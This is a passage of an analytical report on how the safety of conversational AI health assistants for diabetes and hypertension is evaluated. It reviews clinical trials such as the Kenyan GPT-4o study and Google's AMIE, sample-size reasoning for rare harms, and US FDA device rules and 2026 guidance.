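Patients' health may not change much even when good advice is followed. *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* describes a trial by Hicks and colleagues with 2,111 hypertensive patients at 14 practices. Software that advised clinicians raised guideline-based prescribing to 7%, compared with 5% under usual care, but blood pressure control was no better after 18 months. This is unsurprising, because if two more patients in every 100 got a better drug that lowered their blood pressure by 10 mmHg, the average would fall by only 0.2 mmHg.

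Poor test scores are still useful for rejecting a product. An assistant that answers a question about metformin incorrectly when it has all the facts is unlikely to answer correctly when some are missing. A good score is much weaker evidence that the product is safe, because any of the later steps can fail.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the most closely related large trial with patient outcomes, which took place in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without an AI tool. GPT-4o read what the officer typed during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer could ignore the signal and advice, and the patient never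 saw them.

The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or receiving an inappropriate prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI assistance and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without.

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI, whereas the raw percentages favoured the control group. The uneven split of patients across clinics probably explains the difference. For instance, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, and if its patients did worse in general, the raw comparison was biased against the AI. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with both 45% lower and 8% higher odds of failure with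 the AI.

The AI did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the officer recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with assistance. But officers often didn't follow the advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the officers' decision justified in only 28.4%. This under-reliance may be one reason why the advice didn't clearly reduce failures.

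The safety results are reassuring but imprecise. Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the AI. These events affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group, but the interval ranges from 70% lower odds with the AI to almost double the odds. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

The trial is only indirect evidence for our patient, whose risks come from record entries that age over years and from advice she may read alone at night. The trial lasted 14 days, covered mostly infections and other short-term complaints, and gave the AI's advice to a clinician. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55.

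### AMIE: three visits with actors, then one with patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system for medical conversations, comes closer to long-term care. One part talks to the patient and carries a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan from one visit to the next. A second part reads clinical guidelines and writes the plan.

Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played every case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them:

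| Specialists' judgement | Visit 1: AMIE / physicians | Visit 2: AMIE / physicians | Visit 3: AMIE / physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Recommended treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

This is strong evidence that AMIE can write a good plan from a clear history and revise it when new results arrive. The size of its lead over physicians is less certain. Physicians had to type their plans into a form, so some of the gap in precision may come from how much they were willing to write. AMIE's advantage in overall appropriateness also varied between versions of the study. It was significant only at the first visit in the preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), but at all three visits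 in the published version, which used the median of three specialists' ratings.

Both AMIE and physicians did worse on medicines. On the harder questions in a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about drugs, AMIE scored 57.9% when it could look up the answer, compared with 47.8% for physicians. The version of AMIE in the preprint used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model, so current systems may do better.

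More basically, the study is a weak test of long-term safety because the actors' visits were about two days apart, even when the script said two weeks, and an actor's blood pressure doesn't respond to the treatment plan. The cases came from five specialties, including cardiology but not endocrinology, which covers diabetes. Liévin and Palepu (2025), in *From diagnosis to treatment*, a Google post about the work, acknowledge that the simulation left out chart review and electronic health records. AMIE therefore never had to decide whether an eGFR in an old chart was still current.

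AMIE has since talked to real patients, though only once each. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it before an urgent care appointment in Boston. A physician observed every chat and could stop it in case of danger or distress, but never needed to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases analysed.

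In one of the few corrections, the supervising physician told the patient that AMIE had wrongly described a past surgery as upcoming. The error was minor in a single supervised chat, but a record-keeping assistant could store the wrong date and use it for years.

The patients were also easier to serve than many people with diabetes. They had to list English as their main language and use a computer rather than a phone. About half were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers stored AMIE's treatment plans without showing them to anyone. The study is good evidence that a supervised conversation before an appointment is feasible, but it can't show whether AMIE's treatment advice is safe to follow.

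*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2026) analysed 866 conversations in the Google Health app. Some users got an assistant that led them through a series of preparation steps, and others got the same language model with minimal instructions. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared with the structured version and 57.0% with the plain one.

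Clinicians rated the safety of both versions highly, but they saw only the conversation. If the conversation gives the patient's eGFR as 52, a reviewer can't tell that it is now 28. Patients' ratings weren't significantly correlated with clinicians' ratings. The researchers tested only for a moderate or stronger correlation, so there could be a weak one, but patient satisfaction is still a poor substitute for clinical review.

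*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a larger test, a randomised comparison of Google's conversational AI with standard practice among patients of Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing. The study should give better evidence on real patients, although virtual visits for a current complaint wouldn't necessarily test an assistant's use of years of stored history.

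### Trials that measured blood sugar or blood pressure

A few randomised trials of digital coaches and assistants have measured outcomes that matter in diabetes and hypertension. *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults* (2026) reports on a smart-speaker assistant for older people with type 2 diabetes. In *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate an app-based multimodal digital intervention* (2025), Roth, Bretschneider and Schwarz compared a German diabetes app, mebix, with a placebo app. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* summarises a trial by Persell and colleagues of a coaching app for uncontrolled hypertension. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* summarises a trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues in people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but below the threshold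 for diabetes.

| System | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-speaker assistant, type 2 diabetes | Usual care | 12 weeks | HbA1c 0.48 points lower (95% interval 0.11 to 0.85); no difference in blood pressure |
| mebix app, 153 people with type 2 diabetes | Placebo app | 6 months | HbA1c 0.24 points lower (interval from 0.44 lower to 0.09 higher) |
| Coaching app, 333 people with uncontrolled hypertension | Tracking app and home monitor | 6 months | Systolic pressure 2.0 mmHg lower (interval from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher) |
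| AI coach, 368 people with prediabetes | Human coach | 12 months | 31.7% reached a combined target for weight, activity and HbA1c, compared with 31.9% |

The smart-speaker result is the most encouraging because a drop of about half a percentage point in HbA1c is worthwhile. This result and the Stanford insulin trial together suggest that a conversational assistant can help people control their blood sugar for a few months.

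The mebix trial shows why a comparison group matters. HbA1c fell by 0.82 points among people using the app, but this was only 0.24 points more than among people using a placebo app, so the placebo group must have improved by roughly 0.6 points. People often join a trial when their blood sugar is unusually high, and then pay more attention to it. Persell and colleagues' app made patients more confident about controlling their blood pressure but did not significantly lower it, which is another reason not to rely on how patients feel.

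A lower HbA1c doesn't prove that an assistant is safe, because too much insulin also lowers it. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar, so it can look good even if a patient has dangerous lows at night and high readings after meals. A trial of an assistant that discusses insulin has to count episodes of low blood sugar as well as measure HbA1c.

### How much of the research is simulated or brief

Reviews of the field found many studies, but few that could show how assistants affect health over time. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identified 38 studies of patient-facing agents for diabetes, hypertension, obesity and related conditions. Half were technical evaluations, many of which used simulated patients or invented questions. Four were randomised trials, but three were on obesity and one was on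 nutrition.

Only three of the 38 studies reported objective measures of physical health. One was a pilot in Nigeria that followed 50 people with hypertension and had no comparison group, one was an obesity trial, and one had a single participant. Fewer than half of the 38 fully described their safety measures.

Other reviews have similar results. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* (Zhang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) found two randomised trials among 20 studies published up to April 2026. *Using Large Language Models for Chronic Disease Management Tasks* (Serugunda, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies and listed synthetic data and a lack of outside validation among the common weaknesses. The reviews include some of the same studies, so adding their totals together would count those studies more than once. They also can't cover the newest trials.

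Many studies had no follow-up. *Application of AI in Hypertension Health Education* lists one in which three specialists rated ChatGPT's answers to 20 questions at a single time point. The review also lists more thorough trials of older, less capable digital tools. These trials followed around 400 people for about six months.

### How many patients it takes to rule out rare harm

Suppose 300 patients use an assistant for a year and none has a serious injury because of it. The true rate of injury might be zero, or it might be low enough that 300 patients were lucky. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

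(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works well for more than about 30 patients.

| Patients, none of them harmed | Highest rate still plausible | Harmed patients per million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

AMIE had no safety stops in 100 chats, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. Even 3,000 patients without an injury would not rule out thousands of injuries among millions of users.

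The formula applies only when researchers can tell that the assistant caused an injury. People on insulin who have never used a chatbot also have episodes of severe low blood sugar, so a trial usually has to compare two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% a year, researchers need about 3,800 patients in each group. They need more if they randomise clinics or clinicians rather than patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample by 1.5, which would bring the total for both groups here to about 11,500. Simulations based on the Kenyan results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in admissions and deaths.

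Losing contact with patients can make these figures meaningless. The Kenyan researchers lost contact with fewer than 1% of their patients because they kept phoning them. Tan and colleagues sent an app notification after 14 days and got follow-up reports for 95 of 866 conversations (11%). Someone in hospital after a severe episode of low blood sugar is unlikely to answer an app notification, so a trial also needs phone calls and hospital records.

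The length of follow-up matters as well as the number of patients. Following 3,000 patients for a month and following 250 for a year both give 250 patient-years, and the two trials are equally informative if the risk is the same every month. But if the risk grows as entries in the health record go out of date, the one-month trial would miss most of that risk, however many patients took part.

### What long-term records add to a trial

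Most trials start with fresh records, because staff check each patient's medicines at enrolment. If each of eight medicines has a 15% chance of changing in a year, as in the earlier example, about 95% of lists would still be entirely correct after 14 days and 74% after 12 weeks, but only 27% after a year. A short trial tests the assistant when its records are most accurate. Measuring a change in HbA1c takes at least three months, but a year is a more sensible minimum for testing the record, and two years would be better.

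Researchers can plant errors in a copy of a patient's record instead of waiting for every error to occur naturally. Planting a wrong insulin dose in the live record would be unethical. With our patient's consent, they could change her glargine dose from 24 units to 42 in the copy, ask the assistant questions she has asked before, and check whether it detects the error. She would never see the answers. They could also remove a kidney result, add an entry about her father, or leave lisinopril on her medication list after she had stopped taking it.

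Planted errors also help estimate harm that is too rare to count directly. Suppose 4% of patients acquire a wrong dose entry each year, the assistant misses 24% of these errors, and half of the missed errors lead a patient to take an unsafe dose. About five patients in 1,000 would then take an unsafe dose each year (0.04 × 0.24 × 0.5). The 24% is the share of safety-critical discrepancies that Verily's system missed, and the other two figures are invented. A developer could measure each rate with a few hundred cases. The estimate would still need checking against real injuries, because unusual patients might be more likely both to have a wrong entry and to act on it.

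The trial should include patients who change clinics, although researchers often have good reasons to exclude them. *Impact of Clinical Trial Virtualization on Recruitment in Underserved Communities* describes a trial of T2 Coach, a conversational agent for people with type 2 diabetes. The trial excluded anyone who planned to leave their health centre within 12 months. This makes follow-up easier, but patients who move benefit most from an assistant that keeps their history, and are probably also most at risk if it combines their old and new charts badly.

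The model will almost certainly change during a two-year trial. In the Boston study, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients because replies were too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the study therefore tested two systems, each with about 50 patients. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" because newer models may behave differently.

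Repeating a two-year trial for every update would be impractical. A developer could instead keep a fixed set of patient histories with planted errors and run the old and new versions on all of them. Comparing average scores isn't enough, because an update can fix some cases and break others. If the old version gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, but the old version handled 25 of those 40 correctly, the update has created 25 new failures, and someone should examine each of them before release. The histories should include summaries written by earlier versions, because the new version will have to work with whatever those versions stored. For a major change, the developer could also give the update to a random half of users first and compare the two groups' outcomes.

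The comparison group determines what a trial can show. Comparing the assistant with usual care shows whether patients are better off with the whole product. To test whether the stored history helps or harms, researchers would have to give a second group the same assistant with its memory turned off. Staff support can also make the result harder to interpret. *Digital Health Interventions for Type 2 Diabetes* describes a 2023 trial that handled this well by dividing 294 patients into three groups: one with routine care, one with a digital platform alone, and one with the platform and guidance from medical staff.

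### Outcomes a persuasive trial would report

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing outcomes. Some are easy to attribute to the AI, while others, such as deaths, matter more to patients but have many causes. A trial of a record-keeping assistant needs both kinds:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it could reveal about our patient |
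|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar and blood pressure | HbA1c every three months and averages of home readings | Whether her treatment works better |
| Serious harm | Severe lows, falls, kidney injuries and emergency admissions, from hospital records and phone calls | The low that paramedics treated in another state |
| Record accuracy | A pharmacist's check of the stored record every six months | A stopped drug still on her list |
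| Unsafe advice | Review of sampled conversations alongside the full medical record | An instruction to inject 44 units, even if she ignored it |
| Reliance | How often patients follow wrong advice and ignore correct advice | Ibuprofen taken despite a warning |

A pharmacist would check the record by asking the patient to bring all her medicine boxes, then comparing them with the assistant's list and with records from every pharmacy and clinic she uses. The report should give the share of patients whose list is entirely correct, separate counts of outdated, false and missing entries at each check, and how long each error lasted. If the share of correct lists falls from 80% at six months to 50% at two years, the product is getting more dangerous, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

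A trial should report all of this by language and income, because an average can hide a group that does badly. An extraction step that works well in English may drop "esta semana" (this week) when a Spanish speaker mentions skipping her lisinopril. The two Google studies with real patients can't show whether this happens, because both required English. The T2 Coach trial is a better model here because it recruited English and Spanish speakers from six health centres in underserved parts of the New York area.

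A trial needs enough patients from each small group to show that the assistant is safe for that group. If 300 of 3,000 participants speak Spanish and none of the 3,000 is harmed, the researchers can rule out an overall rate of harm above 0.1%, but among Spanish speakers they can rule out only rates above 1%. To rule out rates above 0.1% for Spanish speakers too, they would have to recruit 3,000 of them.

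## When US law treats an assistant as a medical device

In the United States, a developer usually has to show the FDA evidence of safety before release only if its assistant is a medical device. Even then, the evidence may not include a trial, as with UpDoc's clearance. HIPAA and the FTC's privacy rules don't depend on whether the assistant is a device.

### Purpose, claims and design

Federal law defines a device mainly by its purpose. Software is a device under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, according to a summary by the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. The definition does not depend on the technology, so the same language model could be part of a device in an insulin app but not in an app that suggests recipes.

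A product's intended use is the purpose its maker gives it, which the FDA can judge from labels, advertisements, statements by the company's staff and how the product works. OpenAI says that Health in ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which is evidence of its intended use but doesn't settle the question. The disclaimer would be weak evidence if the app showed a number under the heading "Tonight's insulin".

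In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. These include administrative tools, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, some electronic patient records, software that only stores or displays test results, and some decision-support software. The exclusions apply to each function separately, so one assistant can have some functions that are devices and others that are not.

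### Why the decision-support exclusion doesn't cover patients

Decision-support software gives recommendations about a patient's care. It falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four conditions that Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from measuring systems.
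- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It explains the basis of each recommendation well enough that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a program displays "eGFR 28, measured on 2 December. The metformin label rules out use below 30." If it shows our patient's doctor this message and the source of each statement, it could meet all four conditions. If the assistant shows the patient the same message, it fails the third condition because she is not a health professional.

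An assistant that fails the four-condition test loses this exclusion, but that doesn't automatically make it a device. The FDA still has to decide whether its purpose fits the general definition and whether another exclusion applies. There is a good reason to treat software for doctors and patients differently, since a doctor can check a recommendation against what she knows about metformin and most patients can't. But millions of patients already use general chatbots that the FDA hasn't reviewed, while software for doctors has gone through years of argument over the four conditions.

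### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on both decision support and general wellness products, without first asking for public comment. Marty Makary, the Commissioner at the time, presented the revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI, although Gonzalez and Newberger point out that neither document mentions AI specifically.

The FDA's older decision-support guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It takes the same approach to some risk scores, such as one that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours still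 needs review. The agency can withdraw this policy, called enforcement discretion, more easily than Congress could change the law.

Under the guidance, separate readings, such as blood pressure at clinic visits, generally don't form a "pattern", but continuous or nearly continuous measurements do. Software that analyses our patient's clinic readings for her doctor could therefore qualify for the exclusion, while software that analyses the readings a glucose sensor takes every five minutes probably could not. Her morning readings at home are more like the clinic readings, though software that looks for changes across hundreds of them might be harder to classify.

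None of this extends the exclusion to patients. The changes to the wellness guidance matter more to them. The FDA had earlier warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that estimating blood pressure was inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension and so made its product a device. The new guidance allows products to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose for wellness purposes if they meet six conditions. They must:

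- work without piercing the skin or going inside the body
- avoid technology that needs special controls to be safe
- have no disease-related purpose
- not replace a device that the FDA has authorised
- not prompt or guide medical action
- avoid values that look like clinical ones, unless the maker has validated them

A finger-prick meter and a sensor under the skin fail the first condition. A watch that uses light to estimate blood pressure could meet all six.

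Suppose our patient's new watch produces one of these wellness readings, estimating her blood pressure at 128/80, and the assistant imports it from Apple Health. Her arm cuff gives 142/88 the same morning. The watch company has promised that its estimate is only for wellness, but the assistant may use it to judge whether her lisinopril is working. The assistant should therefore store the device type with each reading and leave wellness estimates out of advice about medicines. If its developer designs it to use them for such advice, the developer gives them a medical purpose that the watch company avoided.

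Gonzalez and Newberger also find the wellness guidance inconsistent about thresholds. One passage allows clinical values that the maker has validated, and another rules out clinical thresholds in notifications. A wellness product may say that a professional evaluation could help, but it may not call a reading abnormal. A watch could encourage our patient to see a doctor without telling her that 165/100 is high, which seems more likely to confuse her than to protect her.

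Software that works with an authorised sensor can also fall outside FDA review. In 2024, for example, Dexcom began using generative AI to give wellness recommendations to people who wear its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The company said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first, according to MedTech Dive.

### Four answers for one patient

The rules lead to different results for four things the assistant might tell our patient:

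| Output | Probable status | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| "Your blood pressure on Tuesday was 138/84." | Not a device | Very little, if the software only stores and displays readings |
| "Your HbA1c rose from 7.0% to 7.8% this year, so your average blood sugar has gone up." | Probably free of device rules in practice | When an explanation becomes an analysis meant to guide treatment |
| "Your eGFR is 28. Ask your doctor whether you should still take metformin." | Unclear | Whether leaving the decision to a doctor is enough |
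| "Raise your glargine from 24 to 26 units tonight." | Device, if the maker intends such advice | How to treat a general chatbot whose maker disclaims this use |

The exclusion for storing and displaying results does not cover software that its maker intends to interpret or analyse them. Explaining the HbA1c trend may count as interpretation or analysis, although a leaflet from her clinic would contain a similar explanation. The FDA also has an older policy of not enforcing device rules for low-risk apps that help people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. If the assistant adds that her HbA1c rose because her insulin dose is too low, it goes beyond explaining a result by identifying a cause and implying a remedy.

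The metformin answer is the hardest to classify. The assistant compared her kidney result with the drug's label and found a possible problem with her treatment, which looks like a medical purpose. But it tells her to ask her doctor rather than to stop the drug. She might stop anyway, which would raise her blood sugar, but that is usually less urgent than continuing metformin with an eGFR of 28.

A cautious company could avoid the legal question by replacing the warning with "Discuss your results with your doctor." That vaguer wording is probably more dangerous here, because the patient wouldn't know to ask about metformin, or to do so before spring.

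The insulin instruction fits the definition much more clearly, because changing an insulin dose is treatment. UpDoc's maker sought clearance for software that gives this kind of instruction. A general chatbot is harder to classify when it gives such an instruction during a long conversation, after its maker has stated that nobody should use it for treatment.

### Can an assistant escape the rules by only giving information?

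If a company argues that its assistant is not a device because it only gives information, not treatment, its case is much weaker when the assistant knows a patient's kidney function and medicines. The same argument works for an online encyclopaedia.

First, the assistant may do more than inform. Our patient's earlier chat started with dinner ideas and ended with a question about whether 24 units was enough. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the same concern at the FDA, that a conversation can start with general information and become steadily more directive. To show that its assistant only informs, a company would have to test whether long conversations become directive, because a description of the product can't establish that.

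Information can also serve a medical purpose. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a device even though it displays a dose that the patient injects herself. The definition of a device contains no general exception for products that leave the last step to a person. The company's case is stronger when the information is general. Stating that metformin is unsuitable below an eGFR of 30 is education, but applying that threshold to our patient's latest result is closer to a recommendation. These assistants are attractive because they remember a patient's records, but using those records to tailor answers weakens the argument that they only inform.

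The company can still cite its stated purpose, and a disclaimer that matches the product's design helps its case. The disclaimer helps less if the product invites patients to import their laboratory results and regularly tells them what doses to take. The FDA would have to decide how much of that behaviour the company intended, which is difficult with a chatbot that will discuss almost anything.

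So the general argument fails, although particular functions may still fall outside the definition. That doesn't mean the FDA will act. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently come under its oversight, and quotes Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, as saying that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that consider their tools exempt to reassess that conclusion, especially if patients use the tools, and even if the content is educational.

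It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. UpDoc's maker announced clearance for software with patient-facing language models, but a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. Perhaps the department doesn't count UpDoc because a fixed rule, rather than a language model, sets the dose.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

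On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither final nor draft guidance. According to the FDA's page introducing the paper, it proposes no change in policy, sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

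The FDA's discussion paper also doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That is the most important question for makers of consumer assistants, and the paper's proposals would apply only once it is answered.

For software that is a device, the paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Harm ranges from limited to severe.

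Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports examples that show how the axes work together. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting basal insulin is high, even though the software only provides information and the patient injects the insulin. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

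The insulin instruction belongs in this category because our patient might act on it within minutes, and a wrong dose could leave her unconscious overnight. The FDA also observes that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, so "Take 44 units tonight, and talk to your doctor" would stay in the same category. It is less clear how this applies to the metformin answer, whose only advice is to talk to the doctor.

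The agency is considering ranking patient-facing functions higher because patients may be less able to spot errors. It would judge a conversation by how the conversation could realistically develop, and it would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary trips to the emergency department as harm.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, the software's independence represents probability, because the more freely the software acts, the fewer chances a person has to stop an error. But the probability of harm also depends on how likely the output is to be wrong. Advice based on yesterday's eGFR would have the same position on the grid as advice based on one from 14 months ago, although the older result is far more likely to mislead our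 patient.

### Ten elements, and none for stored history

Before release, the FDA would evaluate a device somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, with examinations first and supervised practice afterwards. The examinations are benchmarks, which a company could run on thousands of test cases without involving patients. They would cover up to ten elements, depending on the product:

| Element | What the tests would examine |
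|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether the device escalates in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long chat draws it into tasks it isn't meant to do |
| Calibration and uncertainty | Whether it admits doubt and defers to clinicians, including on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and reasons not to use a drug |
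| Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks follow-up questions and avoids settling on an answer too soon |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Clear language, empathy, and avoiding pressure or automation bias |
| Robustness | Whether answers stay consistent when wording, order or length of conversation changes |
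| Performance in subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, and human checks before irreversible steps |

None of the ten elements specifically tests whether a device's stored patient history is accurate, though four are related. The calibration element counts false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure, but that information could as easily be an old treatment guideline as an old eGFR. A test of information gathering might reward an assistant for asking our patient what she injected last night. The quantitative tests would catch a dose of 420 units but could miss a mistaken entry of 42, which is a normal dose for many people. Robustness tests include long conversations, but these are much shorter than three years of records from several clinics.

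An assistant could therefore do well on all ten if every test case came with a correct history. This gap would be fairly easy to close, because the FDA wants companies to test the final product as patients will use it, not just the language model. For a record-keeping assistant, that includes the memory. A benchmark or trial could plant errors in the histories and count how often the assistant acts on those errors without checking.

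The FDA would require graders, whether human or AI, to be independent of the company and the model's developer. This guards against lenient grading, but a grader who sees only the assistant's version of the history can't tell that our patient's father takes the 30 units.

### Five ways to confirm the results with patients

After benchmarking, a company would confirm that the device works in clinical use. The paper describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure. The company could run the device on past patients' data, run it silently alongside real care, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study.

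Silent operation, called shadow deployment in the paper, seems especially suitable for a record-keeping assistant. A company could have the assistant maintain our patient's history for a year, hide its answers from her and her doctor, and compare its medicine list with a pharmacist's every few months. This would expose errors that build up slowly without letting them affect her treatment. It wouldn't show whether she would follow bad advice, so it couldn't replace a trial.

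Actors would be less informative here. They can test whether the assistant asks good questions, but their scripts lack the gaps of a real medical history, such as a forgotten prescription from another state.

According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA suggests that many devices could be compared with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians. The panel would need independent information, such as a pharmacy record, to notice errors in the device's stored history.

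### Monitoring and changes after release

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check whether performance worsens as patients, data or models change.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before release examines one version with one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, so it has a commercial interest here, but its argument fits record-keeping assistants well because their histories grow and go out of date after release. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will go through with the trade, because the agency has suggested similar ones before and, in Lenz's experience, has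 been reluctant to make them.

Random checks can also miss rare errors. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose because of a wrong entry, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reviewers would do better to concentrate on conversations about insulin, kidney function and recent changes of medicine, and to check those against outside records.

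The software will keep changing. A company may update its device, or the developer of the underlying model may change that model on its own schedule. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering responses ranging from a note in the company's quality records to new authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan, like UpDoc's, could cover changes the company can foresee.

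Arnold & Porter's list of components that can change includes retrieval strategies, meaning how the software picks facts for each answer. This matters for an assistant with memory because an update could make retrieval faster but leave out lisinopril when our patient asks about painkillers. The advice she gets would then be less safe, even though the language model hasn't changed. A company should test retrieval after every change to it, even if the model is certified.

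The FDA suggests that model developers voluntarily give it a confidential file, which device makers could refer to in their applications. The file would include details such as the model's known failures in healthcare and the developer's promises to announce updates. The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Device makers may have more success requiring notice of updates in their contracts with developers.

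### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Businesses mostly want clearer rules on what counts as a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the framework's grid, and to publish objective criteria with worked examples. It warns that sharp category lines would encourage companies to design products with the lines in mind rather than the risks. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", which could imply that software has human-like judgement.

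The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that raises a topic for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. That contrast fairly describes how the metformin answer differs from the insulin instruction. But the studies of lay people using chatbots suggest that patients have more trouble recognising wrong advice, so the assessment should consider who uses the software as well as what it tells them to do.

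ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, supports the two axes and wants companies to be accountable for their products. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group also wants the FDA to compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get without it. In a rural area, that could mean waiting several months. This is a strong argument for software that adjusts insulin correctly between visits. It doesn't excuse a wrong dose, because getting no advice on a Saturday night would be safer for our patient than being told to inject 44 units.

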